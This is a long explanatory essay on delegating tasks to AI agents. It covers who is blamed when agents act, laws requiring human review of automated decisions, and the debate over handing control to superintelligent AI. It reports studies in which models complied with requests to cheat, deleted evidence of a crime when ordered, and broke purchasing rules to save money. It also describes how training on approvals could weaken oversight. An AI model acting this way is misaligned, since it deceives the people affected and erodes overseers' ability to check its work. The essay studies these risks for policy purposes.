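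Many people who described how they wanted the AI to work wanted to delegate tasks but keep some involvement. One wanted an agent to find suitable appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy. Only 9% of the answers included an explicit request to review the work or make the final decision, but nobody had prompted people to mention approval, and some may have taken it for granted.

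The median amount people were willing to pay was $10 for a single use or $5 a month. For travel, the area they most wanted to delegate, it was only $5 for a single use or $3 a month. If customers won't pay for shopping agents, the companies that make them may charge sellers instead. An agent that earns a commission from certain shops could then steer all its users towards them, a shared bias that would not average out across users.

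## Dishonesty and blame when an agent acts

An agent that earns commission may mislead its own user, but an agent can also mislead other people on its user's behalf. Suppose a user asks an agent to get the best price for her old car. She would profit from a lie she didn't ask for if the agent made up a higher offer to get a buyer to pay more.

### Vague goals and dice

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people take advantage of such arrangements. Participants watched ten die rolls and reported each result, earning one cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60. The stakes were small, but in earlier research this task predicted dishonesty outside the laboratory, such as fare-dodging.

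In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways:

| Who reports | What the person does | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Enters each result | 95% |
| A program that follows rules | States which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Picks one of three sets of past reports: honest, sometimes inflated or always six | About 50% |
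| A program with a goal | Sets a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those offered a program could choose whether to use it. Honesty rates among those who delegated were almost the same.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's dislike of seeing themselves, or being seen by others, as dishonest. Writing a rule to report every roll of one as a six means spelling out the lie. When people instead turn a dial towards profit, the program works out how to raise the total, so they get the money and can still tell themselves that they never asked for false reports.

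Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so random choices would have looked honest 14% of the time, about the rate observed. But random choice would also have led only 14% of people to choose the full-profit setting, and the figures in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* suggest that more than a quarter did. The main results also held when the researchers compared the size of the reports instead of sorting people into categories.

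Other results fit the explanation less well. The researchers expected more people to delegate when the instructions could be vague, but about half delegated with every kind of program. People seem to use deniability when they have it, but not to seek it out. The researchers also hadn't expected honesty to fall to 75% among people who wrote explicit rules, since those people had no deniability. Participants' answers about guilt and other moral emotions showed no clear pattern.

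Participants may also have taken a dial marked "maximize profit" as permission, assuming that a researcher who offers the setting doesn't mind if they use it. Even if this explains part of the result, the result could carry over to work, because an employee whose company gives her such a dial might reason the same way. Köbis and colleagues mention a ride-hailing algorithm that was supposed to maximize profit and urged drivers to relocate to trigger higher fares.

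Delegation can also make people less selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where everyone risks losing money unless the group contributes enough to a shared fund. The temptation to let someone else do the unpleasant part predates AI. The paper describes an older experiment in which people chose human agents to share out money for them and tended to pick those who gave the least away.

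### Agents that carry out the request

People usually instruct current agents in ordinary language, which lets them be as vague or as explicit as they like. In another study, 390 people wrote die-roll instructions for both a human agent and a chatbot. They said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and the rate was about the same for the human as for the chatbot.

Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to act as human agents and offered them up to 50 cents for reporting what the writer of the instructions wanted. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, 42% of the humans complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. When the instructions asked for only a little cheating, the AI tended to be more dishonest than the humans, Zoe Rahwan told Scientific American.

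The researchers then repeated the comparison with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their income, knowing that 35% of what they declared would go to the Red Cross. When asked to declare nothing, 26% of human agents complied, while GPT-4 complied in 61% of runs. This time people did ask machines to be slightly more dishonest, intending them to declare 82.9% of income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents.

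In the die-roll task, 55 of the 390 people told the chatbot to cheat as much as possible. If the requests stayed the same, replacing human agents with GPT-4 would raise the share of tasks that end in full cheating from about 6% to 13%. The number of such tasks could grow further, because people will delegate more often when an agent is always available.

Köbis and colleagues also tested three messages meant to stop the models from cheating: a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. They put each message in the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model) or at the end of the user's request. The ban at the end of the request worked best. In the die-roll task, it was the only one of the six combinations that kept GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 from complying with most requests to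 cheat. GPT-4, the oldest model, mostly refused under all six.

Someone who wants to cheat won't add a ban on lying to her own request, and the researchers doubt that companies could write one for every task. That objection is fair for a general assistant, but a company that sells an agent for filing tax returns knows which lies to forbid and could add the ban to every request automatically. The researchers also suggest always letting people do the task themselves, which 74% of participants said they would prefer in future.

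### Do newer models refuse?

No one seems to have published a replication of these experiments with current models, but there are related tests. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) gave 16 models a fictional job monitoring a company's messages, with orders to obey the chief executive and protect profits. An employee finds evidence of fraud, goes to confront the chief executive, and then writes that he is trapped and bleeding in the basement. The chief executive tells the agent to delete the employee's messages.

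The models deleted evidence in 105 of 160 runs. GPT-4.1 did so in all ten runs, while the newer GPT-5.2 refused every time and tried to get help. Newer models didn't always refuse, though. Gemini 3 Pro Preview deleted evidence in nine of ten runs. The models may have recognised the story as a test, and Rivasseau didn't give humans the same task for comparison.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to help hide a violent crime in all ten of Rivasseau's runs, but it had complied with 98% of the requests to cheat fully at dice. A model that refuses the more serious request may therefore still tell small lies for money, and most dishonesty at work is probably closer to cheating at dice.

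Agents can also break rules when nobody asks them to. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules? (2026)*, agents buying supplies for a company broke its purchasing rules to save money, much as the die-roll program inflated its reports to reach a profit goal. The agents openly justified doing so. If an agent writes down why it broke a rule, its manager will find it harder to claim that she couldn't have known.

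### An AI employee called ALEX-3

How a company describes an agent may also affect who feels responsible for the agent's work. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance for *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts.

About a week later, the researchers gave the managers 20 minutes to review five documents containing planted errors, and 813 managers provided usable responses. The researchers randomly told them that the documents came from an AI tool they had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3 who reported to them, or a human employee called Alex. The documents were the same in every case.

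Across all the managers, calling the AI an employee made no significant difference to the main outcomes. It did make a difference among those whose organisations already had AI agents on their charts:

| | Drafts from an "AI tool" | Drafts from an "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 37% | About 30% |
| Managers who asked for a second review when it could cost them | 50% | About 72% |
| Accountability they assigned to themselves | 51% | About 42% |
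| Accountability they assigned to the AI | 19% | About 27% |

The paper reports a 16% decline in error-catching, but that figure is for a combined score that also penalises false alarms. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports 18% fewer errors found, which is close to the fall in the table.

Wiles thinks the managers who requested extra reviews were passing the work on. She told HCAMag, in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, that these managers feel "it's already not my job". But they may instead have known that they had checked badly. Under the experiment's payment rule, managers gained tickets for requesting a review if they had found fewer than half of the errors, and lost tickets if they had found more. Since they typically found about a third, requesting a review was usually the right choice. Managers in this subgroup who reviewed ALEX-3's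 work also made the right choice about 17 percentage points more often than those who reviewed the tool's. Either way, the employer pays two people to review the work and gets a worse first review.

If the subgroup made up the same share of those who finished, it had only about 190 people, or roughly 60 per label. The shift in accountability is also statistically weaker than the other effects. Organisations that put AI on their charts differ from others, although Wiles and colleagues found that company size, working in technology and daily AI use did not explain the pattern.

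One manager told the researchers about an agent named Kevin. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that when something goes wrong, people at the manager's workplace ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for its errors.

### "The algorithm did it"

Kevin's colleagues may sincerely think he is at fault, but a company can also use that idea as an excuse. Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, calls this "accountability laundering". *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her describing companies that say, "I mean, the algorithm did it." She was speaking after an agent deleted Summer Yue's emails, and she wants audits that trace everything an agent did and who was responsible. Laundering makes it easier for a company to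 avoid the consequences of cheating that a vague goal made easier to start. The company can set a profit target, keep the gains and blame the software if someone complains.

Air Canada tried a version of this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. But according to a page the chatbot linked to, the airline didn't give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

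Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot provided. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

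Moffatt won because the tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so a more careful company might have a defence. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. The Ninth Circuit also treated Perplexity's shopping agent, which does act, as a tool, but it was deciding who had accessed Amazon's computers, not who should pay when an agent causes harm.

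### Blame, liability and the power to prevent

An AI system can't be a defendant or compensate a victim under current American tort law, the law on paying for harm, but jurors may still blame it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 mock jurors cases such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the AI's user and the AI itself. About a third assigned some of the fault to the AI.

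The researchers then explained that an AI can't bear legal fault and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. In the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, they often shifted blame to the victim or the user. Estimates of how often this happened range from 27% to 73% of those cases, depending on the method of calculation.

Suppose a victim loses $100,000, and a juror raises her share of the fault from zero to 5%. She would recover $95,000 under comparative negligence, but nothing under contributory negligence, a stricter rule that bars recovery by anyone even slightly at fault.

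Nguyen and colleagues suggest holding deployers and users of generative AI jointly liable when they fail to take reasonable care, so that a victim could collect all she is owed from either. This would help her if jurors shifted blame to a user with no money, but it wouldn't restore any damages she lost because jurors shifted blame to her.

Onlookers don't always blame people less when an AI is involved. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams (2026)* reports that people held a human more responsible for a bad outcome when the human's teammate was an AI than when it was another person. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment (2026)*, adding a careless developer to the story reduced the responsibility people assigned to the user but barely changed their view of the AI.

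When an AI agent causes harm, moral blame, legal liability and the ability to prevent the harm can each lie with a different party. Suppose the owner of a car dealership tells an agent to maximise profit, suspecting that it may lie. A clerk approves its 300 messages a day, and in one of them the agent invents a rival offer. The owner deserves most of the moral blame, while the dealership would probably have to compensate the buyer. The AI's developer could have trained the model to refuse to lie, and the owner could have banned invented offers. The clerk could have stopped the message only by checking whether the offer was real, and she had only a few seconds to do so.

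Yet the clerk's name appears on the approval. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a system they barely control, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Giving every agent a human owner, as Wiles recommends, could put more people in that position unless the owner can also change the agent's goals, limit what it does and switch it off.

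## Laws that require a person to decide

The dealership's clerk approves messages because her employer chose to have someone approve them. Some laws remove that choice by restricting decisions that software makes alone or by reserving a decision for a licensed professional.

| Law | What it covers | What it requires of a person |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Decisions with serious effects on someone, based "solely" on automated processing | Reconsider the decision if the person affected asks |
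| UK data protection law, as amended in 2025 | The same kind of decisions, if they involve no "meaningful human involvement" | Reconsider the decision if the person affected asks |
| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | Uses of AI that the Act classes as high-risk | Monitor the system and be able to override or stop it |
| California's SB 1120 | Health insurers' decisions on whether care is medically necessary | Make the decision, as a licensed clinician |

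These laws mainly protect the person a decision is about. Article 22 helps someone whose bank lets software refuse her a loan, but not someone who lets an agent pick her own hotel. It would not cover the farm analysts' work either, because they were judging a subsidy, not an individual.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human involvement.

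An organisation can automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It applies when a lender's software refuses an application by itself, but not when the software recommends refusal and an employee studies the file and agrees. The difficult case is an employee who agrees with every recommendation. The EU's data protection authorities say in their guidance that token involvement isn't enough and that the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, but an employee can have both and still never disagree with the software.

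### Why a credit score was the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

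In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU rejected that division of roles. Article 22 applies only to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect the person. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. Software had clearly calculated the score in this case. As for its effect, a German court had already found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

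The court was also worried about a gap in protection. People have a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score to OQ, and the bank couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The court therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. This test is close to asking who holds real authority. The bank had the formal right to lend to OQ whatever her score, but the court looked at how banks responded to low scores and did not need to ask whether an employee had read her application.

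It is unclear how much a lender must rely on a score to count as relying on it "strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that it was not obvious that a score is a decision, and that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. Future cases may lack such a finding. Suppose a bank refuses 95% of applicants with low scores and 20% of those with high ones. The bank may be relying strongly on the score, or people with low scores may also have lower incomes and be refused for that reason. Isolating the effect of the score would require comparing applicants who differ in little else, or showing loan officers the same file with different scores, much as Anthropic's trial randomly varied which option its agent favoured.

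Under the ruling, credit scores are lawful only if one of the exceptions applies. Michalsons, a law firm, notes that the case went back to the German court to decide whether national law provides such an exception.

The court's reasoning could also apply to companies that sell AI agents. If a company's agent ranks job applicants and employers rarely look below the first ten names, the ranking determines the outcome for everyone else. That reasoning suggests the ranking counts as the decision, even though the company can say that employers choose whom to interview.

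### Changes in Brussels and London

Article 22 still has the wording that the court interpreted, although the EU may change it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Its version of Article 22 would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, objected that this moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions (EDRi, 2026).

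The Commission also wanted to loosen the contract exception. Suppose an online lender could have an employee assess each application within two days. On a strict reading, automating the decision isn't "necessary" for the contract, because a person could make it. Under the proposal, the fact that a person could make the decision would no longer rule out automating it. Applicants could still ask for a human to intervene afterwards.

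National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, resisted part of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text that seemed to leave the structure of Article 22 unchanged. A later draft, from May 2026, restored the "right not to be subject" but appears to have kept the looser reading of the contract exception (Council of the EU, 2026). In Parliament, a joint committee draft in June kept most of an earlier version's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

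The Council agreed its position on 21 October. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that talks between the institutions could start only once Parliament had agreed its own position.

Britain has already changed its version of the rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, so a token click doesn't exempt a decision from the rules. But the Act also relaxes them. Organisations can now automate most significant decisions as long as they tell the people affected, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. The stricter limits remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The government can also specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

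### Human oversight in the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR mostly gives people rights once software has made a decision about them. Article 14 of the AI Act applies earlier, requiring companies that build high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, scoring credit and assessing claims for public benefits. An agent that answers its owner's email would usually not count as high-risk.

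The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it is malfunctioning, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

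Article 14 also names automation bias and requires systems to be designed so that overseers stay aware they may rely too much on the recommendations. It is unusual for a law to acknowledge this weakness in its own remedy. Awareness may not achieve much, though. Warning people about a biased writing assistant didn't reduce its effect on their opinions, and doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did much worse when some of ChatGPT's advice was faulty. Being able to reverse a decision is more concrete, but it helps only if the overseer notices a problem.

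Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an omnibus amending the AI Act has delayed it. That omnibus has become law, unlike the separate one for the GDPR. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the Council's adoption to 29 June 2026. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

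### Medical necessity in California

Utah is letting AI issue some prescriptions, but California doesn't let it decide that care is medically unnecessary, which American health insurers often give as a reason for refusing to pay. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an insurer's software may not deny, delay or change care on those grounds. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may do so, and they must consider the patient's own history and the recommendation of the doctor who requested the care.

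Insurers can still use AI to prepare the decision, but the software must use information about the individual patient, not only data about a group. For example, if most people leave a nursing home 16 days after breaking a hip, an insurer can't stop paying for a particular patient on day 17 for that reason alone.

The ban lists denials, delays and changes but not approvals, so insurers seem to have more freedom to automate approvals. This makes sense because a wrong denial harms a patient who may be too ill to fight it, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money, which gives the insurer good reason to look for the mistake.

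### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The best-known dispute over such software concerns nH Predict, an algorithm from a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, America's largest health insurer. It estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or at home after leaving hospital. In November 2023, families of patients with private Medicare plans sued UnitedHealth, saying it had used the estimates to cut off care that doctors considered necessary.

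Coverage of the case often mixes what the families claim with what anyone has established:

| Statement | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time | The families | Allegation |
| Only about 0.2% of patients appealed | The families | Allegation |
| Managers pressed staff to keep stays close to the algorithm's estimate | The families | Allegation |
| The tool is a guide and doesn't decide coverage | UnitedHealth | The company's denial |
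| UnitedHealth's denials of care after hospital rose from 10.9% of requests in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022 | Staff of a US Senate subcommittee, 2024 | Investigators' finding, which doesn't show that the algorithm caused the rise |
| Two claims can go ahead | A federal judge, February 2025 | Ruling on the law, with no finding about what the algorithm did |

The surviving claims, for breach of contract and breach of good faith, depend partly on plan documents that said clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions. These patients may therefore have had a contractual right to a human decision even without a law like SB 1120. The judge dismissed most of the other claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. For the same reason, SB 1120 would probably not protect patients in California with these plans.

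The 90% figure, even if accurate, measures only how often patients win when they appeal, though people often repeat it as the algorithm's error rate. If 0.2% of patients appeal, 10,000 denials produce 20 appeals, and patients win 18 of them. Nobody reviews the other 9,980 denials. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the others is probably lower, though some of them may have been too sick to appeal.

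The third allegation is the most relevant to who decided. If managers did penalise staff for departing from the estimate, the staff had little real authority, and a licence wouldn't have given them more. SB 1120 requires a clinician to make the decision, but it doesn't directly address how employers treat clinicians who disagree with the software.

### Reviewers who can't review

In a 2022 paper, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require. They don't reliably spot the algorithm's mistakes, and they often make its results worse when they intervene. In the radiology studies, doctors also made results worse by overruling an AI that was right. A legal duty to review every case can therefore add errors when the AI is more accurate than the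 reviewer.

Green also objects on political grounds that a promise of human oversight helps an agency adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have trouble defending. If something then goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents make the reviewer's job harder. Someone reviewing a credit score considers one number, but an agent may produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. It also keeps asking its user for permission while she is trying to do her own work, so she starts approving without looking. She usually sees its proposal before she has formed her own view. And like the operators in Bainbridge's plants, she gets out of practice at the work she is supposed to judge.

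Mitchell and colleagues also describe how training could make this worse. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. A tired user tends to approve plans that are confident and easy to skim, so training on her approvals could unintentionally produce more plans of that kind, which are harder to review properly. They describe this as a possibility, and don't show that it has happened in an agent on the market.

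Their slogan, "oversight degrades the overseer", is stronger than the evidence. The fall in polyp detection in Poland fits it, but Penda's clinicians seem to have learned from their alerts. Experienced users of Claude Code approved fewer individual actions but interrupted more often, which looks like adaptation. Mitchell and colleagues question the hope that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that its user is expected to authorise. That difference is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder.

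More control isn't always practical either. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work for agents that take irreversible actions. It adds that effective oversight can require enough resources to undermine the benefit of having an agent work by itself.

### Appeal and responsibility

Supporters of these laws can accept much of this and still want a person involved, because review can give people somewhere to appeal as well as catch errors in advance.

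An appeal avoids several of the problems that make approval unreliable. Suppose a lender's software refuses 2,000 applicants. Reviewing each refusal for ten minutes would take 333 hours, and the reviewer would have only the data the software used. If 100 applicants contest the decision, she can spend an hour on each and finish in 100 hours. Applicants can also give her information the software lacked, for instance that the unpaid debt on file belongs to a sister with a similar name.

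The weakness of appeals is that people have to file them. If the families' figure is even roughly right, almost no one with a UnitedHealth plan did. Appeals therefore protect people better when the organisation explains refusals clearly and makes them easy to contest, and when someone also checks a random sample of uncontested decisions.

The argument about responsibility is less convincing. A named decision-maker gives the affected person someone to hold to account, but in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader notes that a signature "does not tell us who shaped the decision." If the software ranked the options and set the default, blaming the signer is unfair and does nothing to improve the software. Holding the organisation responsible makes more sense, since it can change the software, and the signature can be treated as a record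 of who looked at the case.

### What a regulator could ask to see

A regulator that wants to know whether review is genuine can't learn it from a policy document or a log of approvals. Override rates, which count how often reviewers reject the AI's output, are an obvious place to start, but they are ambiguous. All three of these arrangements would produce an override rate of 3%, assuming that reviewers never reject a correct decision:

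| AI decisions that are wrong | Errors the reviewer catches | Wrong decisions that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | All of them | 0% |
| 5% | 60% | 2% |
| 10% | 30% | 7% |

An organisation can distinguish these cases by planting known errors in the reviewer's queue and counting how many she finds. Airports already test their screeners this way, by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. If she catches 30 out of 50 planted errors, her true detection rate is probably between about 46% and 74%. That range is wide, but it would rule out both the perfect reviewer in the first row and the nearly useless one in the third.

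The planted errors must resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the fakes. The organisation must also remove any that a reviewer misses, so that nobody loses a loan or a nursing home bed because of a test.

Mitchell and colleagues list other signs that a reviewer's attention may be fading. Review times may fall while approval rates stay the same, or fail to rise when cases get more complex. A reviewer who stops asking for more information when the stakes go up may have stopped reviewing. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed off on 300,000 denials in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report, but if the figures are right, requiring a licensed doctor's signature would not have prevented such quick reviews.

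None of these measures should become a target. If a regulator required an override rate of at least 5%, reviewers would reject correct decisions to reach the quota. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff instead of improving oversight.

Planted errors do not work for judgment calls, because there is no known mistake to insert. A regulator could instead ask for the same comparison that would test the AI arbitrator, in which reviewers decide some cases without seeing the AI's recommendation. If their decisions are much closer to the AI's when they do see it, the AI is influencing them, though possibly because it is right.

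Green proposes that agencies produce this evidence before they adopt an algorithm. They would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show that the planned oversight works, and the public would get a say before it went into use. This puts the burden on the organisation that wants to automate, which can afford the tests. It would also delay systems that are better than the people they replace, so the amount of evidence required should probably depend on how much harm a wrong decision can do.

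### The argument over superintelligence

Lawmakers wrote these rules for lenders, insurers and employers. In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about whether people should keep making the important decisions if AI becomes far more intelligent than humans.

On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so it doesn't show how many employees hold this view. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

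The reasoning Mills describes extends a familiar argument about self-driving cars, which holds that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. By the same reasoning, once AI is shown to be better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. In a February interview, Amodei had favoured letting AI make "life-critical" decisions, and said that society would need time to get used to it. Amodei had also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

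Amodei rejected the report the same day. In a post quoted in Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should not trade self-determination for efficiency or security. He also accused Axios of blurring the difference between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) points out that the post didn't address his earlier remarks. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its reporting.

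Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said, "I want people to have the agency over the future", and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Neither named Anthropic. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for talking about human control without substantially changing what they build.

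The three executives' stated positions are closer than the headlines suggest. All three say people should stay in control, while selling systems that do more and more work without supervision. Their statements are weak evidence of what any of them would do, because they serve the executives' companies at a time when the public is turning against AI.

The comparison with cars works best where people agree on the goal. Nearly everyone wants fewer road deaths, and researchers can count them. Researchers have no similar measure of how much a health insurer should spend on nursing homes or how many risky borrowers a bank should accept.

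Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is clear for a car or a cancer drug, but less clear for the decisions in this section. An AI that assesses one insurance claim is completing a task, but if it assesses every claim for millions of patients, it is also setting a policy on who gets care. Wang and Altman's promise of human control has a similar gap, because a bank can have a person sign every loan decision and still refuse almost everyone with a low score.
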